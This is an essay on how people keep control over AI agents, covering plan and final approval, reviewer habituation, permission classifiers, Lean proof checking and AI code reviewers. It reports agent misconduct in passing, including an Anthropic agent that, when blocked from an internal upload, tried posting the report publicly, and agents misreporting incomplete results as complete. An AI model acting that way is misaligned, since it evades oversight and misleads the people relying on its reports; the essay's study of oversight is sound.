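The main objection to keeping only the structure is that a person who approves a plan cannot see an error in how the agent carries it out. In one of the tasks that He and colleagues used, planning a trip to Japan, the agent made a sound plan but often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Because the plan was already sound, being able to edit it made no useful difference. When the agent carried out the plan automatically, 3% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result, compared with 6% of those who couldn't. When people could check and correct each action, 22% to 23% succeeded, whether or not they had been able to edit the plan.

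A sound plan can even make an error harder to find. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to use Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The obvious plan is to look up the prices, add them up and compare them, which looks sound. But in one case from the paper, the agent assumed that the user did not live in Washington state, and a step called "look up the prices" would not reveal that assumption.

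Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried different ways of summarising an agent's work for the user. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart, the summary that most emphasised the process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. In a final study, the researchers tested a display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Each study had only 12 participants, so the results are tentative, but they suggest that a list of assumptions mainly helps people who check them.

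Some consequences of an agent's work do not show in the plan or in the finished product. An agent can build a working program but run a command that deletes data or leave a password exposed in a file. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Developers reported stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. A good plan can reveal the first two problems in advance, but someone has to compare what the agent did with what the plan allowed to notice the third.

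Given this objection, approving a general plan is not enough to keep people in control. The objection is weaker when the plan is specific about the right things, because some errors in the execution will then visibly contradict the plan.

### How detailed a structure must be

The school-meals agent could have presented either of these plans before it started:

| Step | General plan | Specific plan |
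|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean the data | Define the population: 2,000 pupils on the September list, 1,000 in each group |
| 2 | Merge the two lists | Match the pupils with the July list, keep everyone, and report how many are missing from it |
| 3 | Calculate average attendance | Average the pupils' attendance rates, counting each pupil once |
| 4 | Compare the groups | Compare the two averages and give the number of pupils behind each |

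The general plan allows both the misleading gain of 2.0 points and the correct loss of 0.6. An official could approve it, read the finished report and find that the agent had done everything it promised, because many analysts would describe dropping incomplete records as cleaning the data. Under the specific plan, a table of 1,880 pupils is plainly wrong, and the official can see this by comparing two numbers, without reading any code.

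Both plans have four steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how much control a plan gives. In three of the four sets of tests that Mozannar and colleagues ran, the median plan had only two steps, which might be enough to look up a fact on a website. A plan with 70 steps could still hide the leavers if one step was "clean the data", and fewer people would read it to the end.

The structure needs to state each choice that could change the conclusion, clearly enough that the finished work can be checked against it. In the school-meals plan, these choices are the population, the treatment of leavers and the weighting. Leaving out even one could mislead the council. For example, if the plan fixed the population but not the weighting, the agent could still count school days instead of pupils and report a gain. The official can leave the layout of the code and the colours of the charts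 to the agent.

In software, the equivalent of "2,000 pupils" might be a rule that only a patient's own doctors can open the patient's file. "Add a login system" would be too vague, because a program could have one and still show every file to everyone who logs in. For a newspaper article, the outline might state which document supports each accusation, so that an editor can look for the document.

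As with the goal, people cannot always settle all of these choices in advance. It then makes sense for them to let the agent do the first steps, and to complete the plan after looking at what it found, as many of the developers did. This takes more time than approving everything at the start, but far less than watching every command the agent runs.

Even a specific structure helps only if someone checks the result against it. For example, an agent can write "2,000 pupils" in the report because the plan says so, even though the table used to calculate the averages contains 1,880.

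## Keeping final integration and approval

People usually look at an agent's work before it takes effect, whatever else they hand over to it. They can integrate the pieces themselves, reworking them until they fit, or just approve the finished whole.

An official who integrates the school-meals report has to combine the agent's averages, the department's own records of the programme and some draft text into one document. If the official only approves the report, they open a finished document with a tidy table, see nothing wrong and sign because the council meets the next day. Microsoft Research describes a worker in a similar position, who lets AI prepare the slides and then worries about becoming a "professional validator of robots' opinions".

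### The argument for a last human gate

Approval takes little time, works for any kind of task and seems to give a person the last word. Even if the agent chose the question, the plan and every step, nothing leaves the department until the official approves it. This argument implies that people can safely give up everything else.

The argument works if reviewers see what matters, can spot errors in it, have time to check and are free to refuse. These conditions hold when someone confirms an appointment, but any of them can fail in more complicated work.

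Reviewers depend on what the agent shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval request that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses actions that are harmless alone but harmful together. An agent might copy customer records into an empty folder and later make the folder public, and a person who judges each request separately could approve both.

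Reviewers can also read an error without recognising it. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

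Refusing can create problems for the person who refuses. An official who rejects the report on the evening before the council meets will have nothing to present. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a sales representative said that missing a daily quota could mean losing the job, which left little time to think about what the AI produced. Refusing one action also may not stop an agent, because agents look for other ways to reach the goal. When an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

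### Programmers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers better conditions than most approvers have. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, whose code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two and contained a silent defect in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the code through ready-made checks before handing it in. These checks did not detect the silent defects, but the instructions warned that they covered only basic functions.

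Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to calculate what each club member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example would not necessarily reveal this error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a £20 charge and a £20 refund would reveal it, because the member should owe nothing.

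Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 tasks through the steps between receiving the code and repairing it:

| What the participant did | Tasks that got this far | Defects missed just before this step |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | – |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 | 6 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 |
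| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more defects without examining a specific risk, which brings the total to 28.

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant either relied on the required checks or did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Most people who missed a defect had therefore made some effort, but they had not run a test that would have come out differently if the code was wrong. In five other misses, the participant ran such a test and looked at the result but did not see what it meant.

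Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent longer on the tasks in which they found the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but finding a defect creates extra work, so this doesn't show that slower review would have caught more.

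The share of errors people miss varies by task, so the 39% is not a general rate. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in a task where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Some also said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But they had a written list of requirements and only one function to check, while the official has a long report and a two-line request. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving final approval to the user is not enough to establish meaningful human responsibility.

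### Testers and a dangerous command

Anthropic tested a simpler kind of approval, in which a person allows or refuses a single action. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one of the agent's ordinary permission requests on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no real effect.

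Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automatic classifier run on the same commands blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped six that it had allowed. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, so human approval would have added very little to the classifier.

Refusals also became rarer as sessions went on, falling from about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures come from different people, and those who got through many requests may have been less careful from the start. Even early in a session, before testers had much reason to be tired, about five in six approved a clearly dangerous command.

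The testers worked in a test environment where they could not damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. Anthropic was also making the case for its classifier. Simon Willison, a programmer who wanted more independent confirmation of some of the company's other safety claims, still agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real".

Real sessions also give some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a database in use. The figure was 2.4% for those with the classifier. Users chose between the two arrangements themselves, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

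### Code reviewers over seven months

The official might approve only one report a week, which is different from approving fifty requests in an afternoon. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether scrutiny also declines over months, using data on people who review code for public software projects. When an agent proposes a change to a program, a reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes. The data covered 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten proposals from agents.

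Reviewers approved 27.9% of proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The increase was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more likely to approve proposals, and 28% became less likely. Meanwhile, comments on particular lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79, and reviewers asked for changes half as often.

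Yu and colleagues have some evidence that the rise in approval was not caused by the agents improving. Approval depended more on how many reviews a person had already done than on the date, and the proposals did not get smaller. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

The study doesn't measure code quality, so none of this settles the matter. As reviewers gained experience, they may have learned which tasks suit an agent and so received better proposals. Yu and colleagues consider the drop in comments a sign of habituation, but reviewers would also comment less if they found fewer problems. The median time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because proposals waited longer in a queue and not because people read them more slowly.

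The study therefore shows that people approve more and comment less, but it doesn't show that they let more errors through. Anthropic's experiment could measure errors because the command was known to be dangerous, but its sessions were short. Given both results and the older research on automation complacency, an official's thirtieth approval is probably less careful than the first.

### More interruptions and better checks

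People can stop approving individual actions without giving up oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

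Anthropic's interpretation is that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and could well be an improvement. Approval requests appear whether or not anything is wrong, and people learn to click them away, but they usually have to notice something themselves before they interrupt.

But the increase is small, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Many interruptions are also not corrections. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others occurred because users had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they correct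 or inform the agent in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention.

Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. The company expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. The official has sent off a request and gone to a meeting, and so has even less chance to interrupt.

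Stronger contrary evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' study, in which programmers became much better at fixing silent defects with practice. They fixed 10 of 36 in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They went beyond the required checks about as often in both rounds, in about 92% of tasks in the first and 91% in the second. But they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, and their checks seem to have become more relevant to the task.

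Between the rounds, participants had seen the results for their first three solutions. One participant had expected to do well on all three, learned that one solution had failed, and concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions". People rarely get this kind of feedback in ordinary work. The official won't hear that last month's report left out 120 pupils, because nobody knows it did. The improvement may also come partly from familiarity with the study. It did not make participants' confidence more accurate, since they were about as confident in the second round as in the first and still missed nearly half of the defects.

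People also seemed more alert after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after code that failed the checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence that a single success can restore misplaced trust.

### Whether integration works better

A person who assembles the work has to handle its pieces, and might notice things an approver would not. The best evidence about how people do this comes from Lee and colleagues. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of these, or 59%.

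They did some of that thinking while fitting the AI's output into their own work. A former auditor who used ChatGPT to summarise past jobs for a CV noticed that some of the text did not apply to the role, or even to the country, and had to work out which regulations were relevant instead of copying everything. An approver could have found the same errors, but they are harder to miss when you ask whether each sentence belongs in your CV.

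In other cases, integration was mainly a matter of style. Thirty-six participants described selecting the relevant parts of a response, and 45 described changing its tone or wording. One researcher replaced phrases such as "groundbreaking and fundamental analysis" because they did not suit a scientific abstract. That edit may improve the abstract without showing whether the analysis is correct. An official could spend an hour making the school-meals report match the department's style without checking how many pupils it covers.

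People may also edit a text less when it most needs checking. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that users often accept AI-written text with little change. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors edited research abstracts less when they thought the abstracts were easier to read, and that they rated AI-written abstracts as more readable on average. Readability has little to do with whether a number is right, so people may check for mistakes less carefully when an agent writes well.

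Confidence showed a similar pattern in Lee and colleagues' survey. The odds that a participant reported critical thinking were about half as high for each additional point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale. Participants who were more confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the result reported more critical thinking. The survey relies on what people noticed and remembered about their own thinking. It doesn't establish causation or measure how many errors people found.

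No controlled experiment seems to have compared integration with approval. Such an experiment would give one group a finished report and another the same material in pieces, with the same hidden defect in both, and count how many people in each group found it. Until someone runs it, the case for integration depends mostly on reasoning about when assembling a report would expose an error.

Suppose the caterer charges the city £450 for every pupil enrolled in September, including those who later leave. The department's accounts show a bill of £450,000 for the programme. The official wants the report to include the cost per pupil, so they divide the bill by the number of pupils behind the agent's average:

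£450,000 ÷ 900 = £500

The contract price is £450 per pupil, so £450,000 would pay for 1,000 pupils. To explain the difference, the official has to ask what happened to the other 100, which nobody asked in the original story.

The official found the error because they had to reconcile two figures from different sources. If the agent had written the section on costs from its own table, it might have reported £500 throughout, and the pieces would have agreed. Integration can reveal contradictions between pieces, but not a mistake they all share. Whether it reveals an error also depends on what the agent hands over, since an official who receives only the averages of 92% and 90% doesn't have the number to divide by.

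A programmer who connects an agent's code to an existing program may find that the two use different date formats. A researcher who adds a new result to a table of earlier ones may notice that the sample sizes differ. Pasting finished sections into a template involves no such comparison and is hardly more than approval, although the person who does it may well feel that they wrote the report. People who integrate the work properly lose some of the time the agent saved. One participant in the survey found that adapting AI-written code to existing code took more effort than writing the code themselves.

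### Ways to prompt closer review

Organisations will continue to rely on approval for much of their work, so it is worth improving. Telling people about the dangers is probably not enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or other concerning practice with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers who use agents heavily may hear about more incidents and also approve more, but the gap remained after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents.

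Asking for approval less often is more promising. In Anthropic's February analysis of nearly a million actions by agents, a model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. The model could be wrong in individual cases, and reversible errors can still go unnoticed. Fewer requests would not solve the whole problem, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

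People could also make some decisions once, in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines letting users write standing rules that an assistant follows or uses to decide when to ask. An official might write "Never leave a pupil out without telling me." Users can think calmly when they write a rule before the work starts, but they have to foresee what could go wrong, which is also the difficulty with writing a detailed goal.

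When a permission request appears, it should show what approving it would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes a screen that links the agent's earlier actions to their combined consequences instead of listing them chronologically. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should make clear whether the user could recover from the action. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some indirect support for showing people concrete evidence like this. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve risky actions, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files, without close review, though they may simply be more careful people.

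Another approach is to make reviewers think before they decide. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people relied less on wrong AI recommendations if they had to wait for the output or update it interactively. Simple explanations worked less well, and Ghosh and colleagues note that explanations alone do not solve the problem. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes "provocations", short critiques or alternatives displayed next to an AI's answer, and reports that earlier studies found more scrutiny when people saw them. But Ghosh and colleagues got inconsistent results when they tried questions about assumptions, so the wording and timing evidently matter. Reviewers could get used to dismissing a critique such as "consider whether the data is complete".

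Reviewers also need to learn when they were wrong. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside the defects found later. They also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. These suggestions are untested, but the improvement between rounds in the programming study is a good reason to try them. A department could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally plant a harmless error in a report before approval. This would show how often its approvers notice errors, which a count of signatures does not.

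Planted errors have to resemble the real ones. An official who has learned to catch misspelt school names and percentages above 100 could still sign the table with 92.0% and 90.0% in it. Showing the number of pupils counted beside the signature box would help much more, but someone first has to decide that this number is worth checking.

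## Keeping control of how the work is checked

Deciding to check the number of pupils requires knowing what would show that the work is right. Carrying out the check may take no judgement, and an agent can count the rows in a table faster than any official. But an agent that also chooses the checks may choose ones that reveal no errors. The misleading school-meals report would have passed if the agent had checked only that its code ran, that both averages lay between 0% and 100%, and that the text agreed with the table.

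If the official had told the agent to report how many pupils the averages covered, its answer of 1,880 instead of 2,000 would have exposed the error. Perhaps people can hand over the checks as long as they decide what counts as passing. The strongest argument for this comes from mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In the proof language Lean, an author states a theorem precisely and supplies a proof. A small core program, the kernel, then checks whether each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or a few basic assumptions called axioms.

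The everyday sign of success is a pair of blue ticks beside the theorem. These are not enough for AI-written proofs, because a theorem can earn its ticks while relying on another theorem whose proof is unfinished. A separate command lists the axioms behind a theorem and reveals such gaps. The reference manual for Lean goes further and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. It recommends a stricter procedure for them:

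1. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves out the proof.
2. The other party, such as an AI system, submits a file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. A tool called comparator tests whether the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use.
4. Several independently written kernels check the proof, so that a bug in one of them is unlikely to matter.
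5. Comparator confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.

Here a person decides what has to be proved and computers do all the checking. Lean cannot take over the person's part because it can confirm that a statement has a proof but not that the statement says what people meant, as with the faulty definition of odd numbers.

Checking what a formal proof claims to prove also takes far less reading than checking the proof itself. The formal proof of the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions described in *Numina Fuse* (2026) has about 650,000 lines, about 592,000 of them added in a final 12-day phase when AI agents worked largely by themselves. The theorem fits in one sentence: every compact set in three-dimensional space that contains a line segment of length one in every direction has dimension three. For an earlier group of ten results from OpenAI, a reader has twelve formal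 statements to check instead of 249 pages, according to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

### The local smoothing proof

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. Roughly, a wave may become extremely concentrated for an instant, but it is much less concentrated at a typical moment. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Other mathematicians already treat that question as closed, for example in *A Kakeya estimate for sticky sets using a planebrush* (2026), which offers a different route to part of the result.

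OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, calls the company's new manuscripts "a form of raw research data". People don't have to follow the AI's reasoning to know that such a proof is valid, although whether they understand it is a separate concern. But someone has to read the formal statement and recognise it as Sogge's conjecture. If the statement had mistakenly covered only two dimensions, a case mathematicians had already proved in 2019, Lean would still have accepted the proof. An expert would quickly notice the missing dimensions, but a mistake in a definition could take much longer to find.

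A paper can also contain more than its formal theorem covers. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT, and holds that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. OpenAI's algorithm takes a time of roughly 2 raised to some power. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, compared the power in the paper with the one in the Lean theorem. Leaving out constant factors, they are:

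- **Paper:** n × log log n ÷ √(log n)
- **Lean theorem:** n × (log log n)² ÷ √(log n)

Both grow more slowly than n, so either is enough to refute the hypothesis. But it would be wrong to describe the paper's faster running time as "checked in Lean". OpenAI's December papers on four-dimensional spheres also claim more than their Lean proof establishes. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one "exotic" sphere exists, which disproves the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The papers argue that there are infinitely many.

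Some formal proofs also assume earlier results without proving them. The partial Lean check in *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) relies on 16 results from the literature for quaternionic dimensions up to 12, and on 17 for quaternionic dimensions 13 and 14. (One quaternionic dimension counts as four ordinary ones.) This is sensible, but a mistake in one of those results could undermine the theorem, and Lean would not detect it.

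Reading the formal statements takes little work, but people can still neglect it. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers on 6 October. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, counted 722 papers in the release, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It reported that nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on that code. The formal checks are still worth having. Three of the papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

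### A healthcare platform built by agents

Most work has nothing like Lean to check it. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a platform that helps a healthcare practice with notes, scheduling and payroll. The woman in charge of the platform, whom they call the operator, had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it alone. One coding agent wrote the software, other agents reviewed it, and automatic monitors tracked it as it ran. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

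She controlled the platform mainly at the points where an agent's output would last or have consequences, rather than by reading its code. She described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. Agents could suggest lessons to carry into later sessions, but she decided which to keep. She tried out changes on a private copy of the system, and nothing went live without her approval. The agents also had no access to the live data.

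She also told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," so the project included recreating known failures to confirm that the tests caught them. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her collection of checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when building it. The collection covered 69 of the 84 relevant items, or 82%. That is impressive for someone without training, but it doesn't prove that the platform was secure.

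This arrangement worked well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as it should. But she could not see whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished, and for these she depended on what other software reported. Some of those reports were misleading:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate events had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and produced no failure message, so nothing looked wrong.
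- One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

Suppose that out of 100 checks, 88 pass, 2 fail and 10 never run. If the pass rate counts only the 90 checks that ran, it is 97.8%, although only 88% of all the checks passed. The school-meals agent made the same mistake when it left out the missing pupils and presented the remaining pupils as the full group.

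### Four questions to ask of a check

Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these incidents. They can be put as questions about any check, including the official's count of pupils.

| Question | What went wrong on the platform | How the pupil count could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it observe the intended outcome, or only something that usually goes with it? | Monitors recorded backup events, not usable backups | Count the pupils in the table behind the averages, and ignore the number in the text |
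| Is there evidence that it ran? | An audit stopped silently | Show when the count ran and on which file |
| Do missing or empty results stay visible? | The pass rate left out checks that returned nothing | Treat a blank count as a failure |
| Could a wrong result set off something harmful? | A monitor kept "repairing" work that was fine | Alert the official to a mismatch, but don't let the agent change the records |

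People who hand over the checks need to decide what would show that the work is right, and they also need to know whether each check ran and what it covered. The operator chose many of her checks sensibly but was still misled, and she had to find out from incidents what her checks had actually done. Lean users can get much of this information from the software by rerunning the check and listing the axioms the proof relies on.

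A check that does well on all four questions still supports only one claim. A correct count of 2,000, for example, would not show how the agent weighted the averages.

The study covers one operator and one platform, and the operator had helped design the arrangement she described. It can't show that her platform had fewer defects than one built in the usual way. The failures she reported are more convincing than the successes, because the researchers could look for them in the project records and she had little reason to invent them.

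### How much AI reviewers catch

A second AI system could look for errors that nobody thought to check for. The operator used such reviewers and gave them no access to the conversation in which the first agent had written the code. But they came from the same model family as that agent, so they may have shared its blind spots. AI developers now do something similar on a larger scale, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the Singapore Consensus that people may struggle to verify this kind of oversight.

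In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to public software projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later identified and fixed. The reviewers were not told that the changes contained bugs. The best one, which ran on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. A model released earlier in 2026 had scored 47.7%, so the best score has probably risen again since.

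The reviewers did worse on some changes than on others:

- They missed more bugs in large changes, and in changes that mixed several kinds of files, such as program code, tests and settings.
- They missed more when the change was itself meant to fix a bug, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked.
- They had trouble with bugs that don't show in the changed lines and require knowledge of the rest of the project.
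- Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from a large company's private code, where fewer bugs showed in the changed lines (23%, compared with 46% in the public projects).

Across the leading models, the AI reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They read a lot of code but seldom ran it. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The reviewers took their standard of correctness from the work they were reviewing, which is a good reason for a person to supply that standard separately.

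Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs in their collection. This figure is less informative than it looks because they built the collection so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was accepted and missed the other half. The AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, which gives 50% + (0.5 × 64.2%) = 82.1%. The collection also excludes bugs that nobody has found.

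They conclude that a software change can skip human review only when it is narrow and little depends on it. For other changes, an accountable person should make the final decision. They also recommend telling AI reviewers what matters in a project and giving them the background knowledge they lack. Given how many errors people approve, informing AI reviewers in this way may help people stay in control more than making the final decision does.

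### The time objection

Choosing checks, confirming that they ran and reading the results all take time. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this defeats the purpose of using AI for much of the work that police forces want it to do. They exempt older systems that produce a single risk score, because a person can weigh the score against other things they know. When an AI system writes a whole analysis, however, a reviewer can find an error only by already knowing the correct analysis or working it out. On their view, real oversight therefore removes the time saving, because the reviewer either didn't need the system or has to repeat its work.

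Invented hours for the school-meals report make the objection concrete. Suppose the official would need 20 hours to write it without an agent.

| What the official does | Directing the agent | Checking | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report and signs it | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 18 hours |
| Repeats the whole analysis | 1 hour | 18 hours | 19 hours | 1 hour |
| Chooses checks and reads the results | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5 hours | 15 hours |

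The third row is possible because some errors are much easier to detect than to correct. For example, the official can tell from the count of pupils that something is wrong, but not what the correct difference is. If only the first two rows were possible, Relins and Birks would be right, because the official could either save 18 hours and miss the leavers, or find them and save almost nothing. If three of the four hours went on deciding what to check, the official could reuse most of that thinking next year, and the total would fall to about two hours.

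The check in the third row is not always available. Suppose an AI system summarises a two-hour police interview and leaves out one remark about a threat. There is no total to compare, and the only sure way to discover the omission is to go through the interview. Relins and Birks mostly discuss this kind of work, and their argument is strong there. Research on software also gives their argument some support. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews neither saved expert developers time nor helped them find more of the serious bugs.

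### Verifiability, reversibility and stakes

The objection therefore shows that some work is a poor candidate for delegation, not that all of it is. Wu and colleagues, whose AI-run social survey appeared earlier, propose a rule for telling the difference. People can delegate more when three things are true:

- **Verifiability:** a qualified person can inspect the output and identify a failure.
- **Reversibility:** someone can correct an error before it does serious harm.
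- **Bounded stakes:** the consequences of a wrong or delayed decision are limited.

Wu and colleagues accept that gains lose value when checking uses up the time saved, so the rule already accounts for part of the objection. Under this rule, the school-meals calculations are better suited to delegation than the interview summary because they are quicker to check. The conditions can also partly make up for one another. An AI system can write the whole proof of a mathematical theorem, even if a great deal may depend on it, because Lean makes the proof so easy to verify. People can also delegate a staff newsletter, although few can say exactly what makes one good, because a poor one does little damage.

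Relins and Birks describe a harder case for the rule. An AI system summarises incident reports for a police force, which looks like routine administration. Then a supervisor reads a summary when deciding whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The supervisor can correct a bad summary at any time, but if nobody steps in, they may not be able to undo the harm. The stakes depend on who uses the summary and for what, and the person who approved the system may not have foreseen either.

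The rule gives the wrong answer when applied once to "summarising reports", but does better when applied to each use of the summaries. Suppose a supervisor handles 30 incidents in a shift, and needs one minute to read a summary or ten to read a full report. Reading every report would take five hours and make the summaries pointless. The supervisor could instead read in full only the reports that involve a child or a vulnerable adult. The summary may leave out that detail, so the officer who attended the incident could mark those reports. If there were six, the supervisor would need 60 minutes to read them and 24 to read the other summaries, or 84 minutes in all. Officers will sometimes forget to mark a report, so this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

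Relins and Birks would not be satisfied with this, because they want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers have worked out how to evaluate it for particular police tasks. The rule also supports a pause for tasks where nobody can yet say how a failure would show, because it allows more delegation only where people can identify failures. It doesn't support a pause for tasks with good checks that take little effort, although Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can reliably sort police work into high and low stakes.

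They also point out that harm can build up from many small decisions. An AI system that sorts incoming reports might consistently give low priority to a type of crime that mostly affects one group. Each decision might look defensible by itself, and a supervisor could reverse it. Reading a few reports would probably not reveal the pattern, but a monthly count of priorities by type of crime could, if someone had thought to ask for it.

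## Keeping enough skill and understanding to intervene

Someone who has cleaned attendance data knows to ask about pupils who left during the year. They have probably seen a list shrink after a merge, looked for the missing pupils and found that most had moved away. An official who has always left this work to an AI agent can sign the report with the same authority, but has no particular reason to count the pupils.

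### The argument for keeping some execution

This suggests that people should go on doing some of the execution themselves, even where an AI agent does it better. The argument has three steps:

1. To control a task, people must be able to judge the work and step in.
2. That ability depends on practice.
3. Delegating the work removes the practice.

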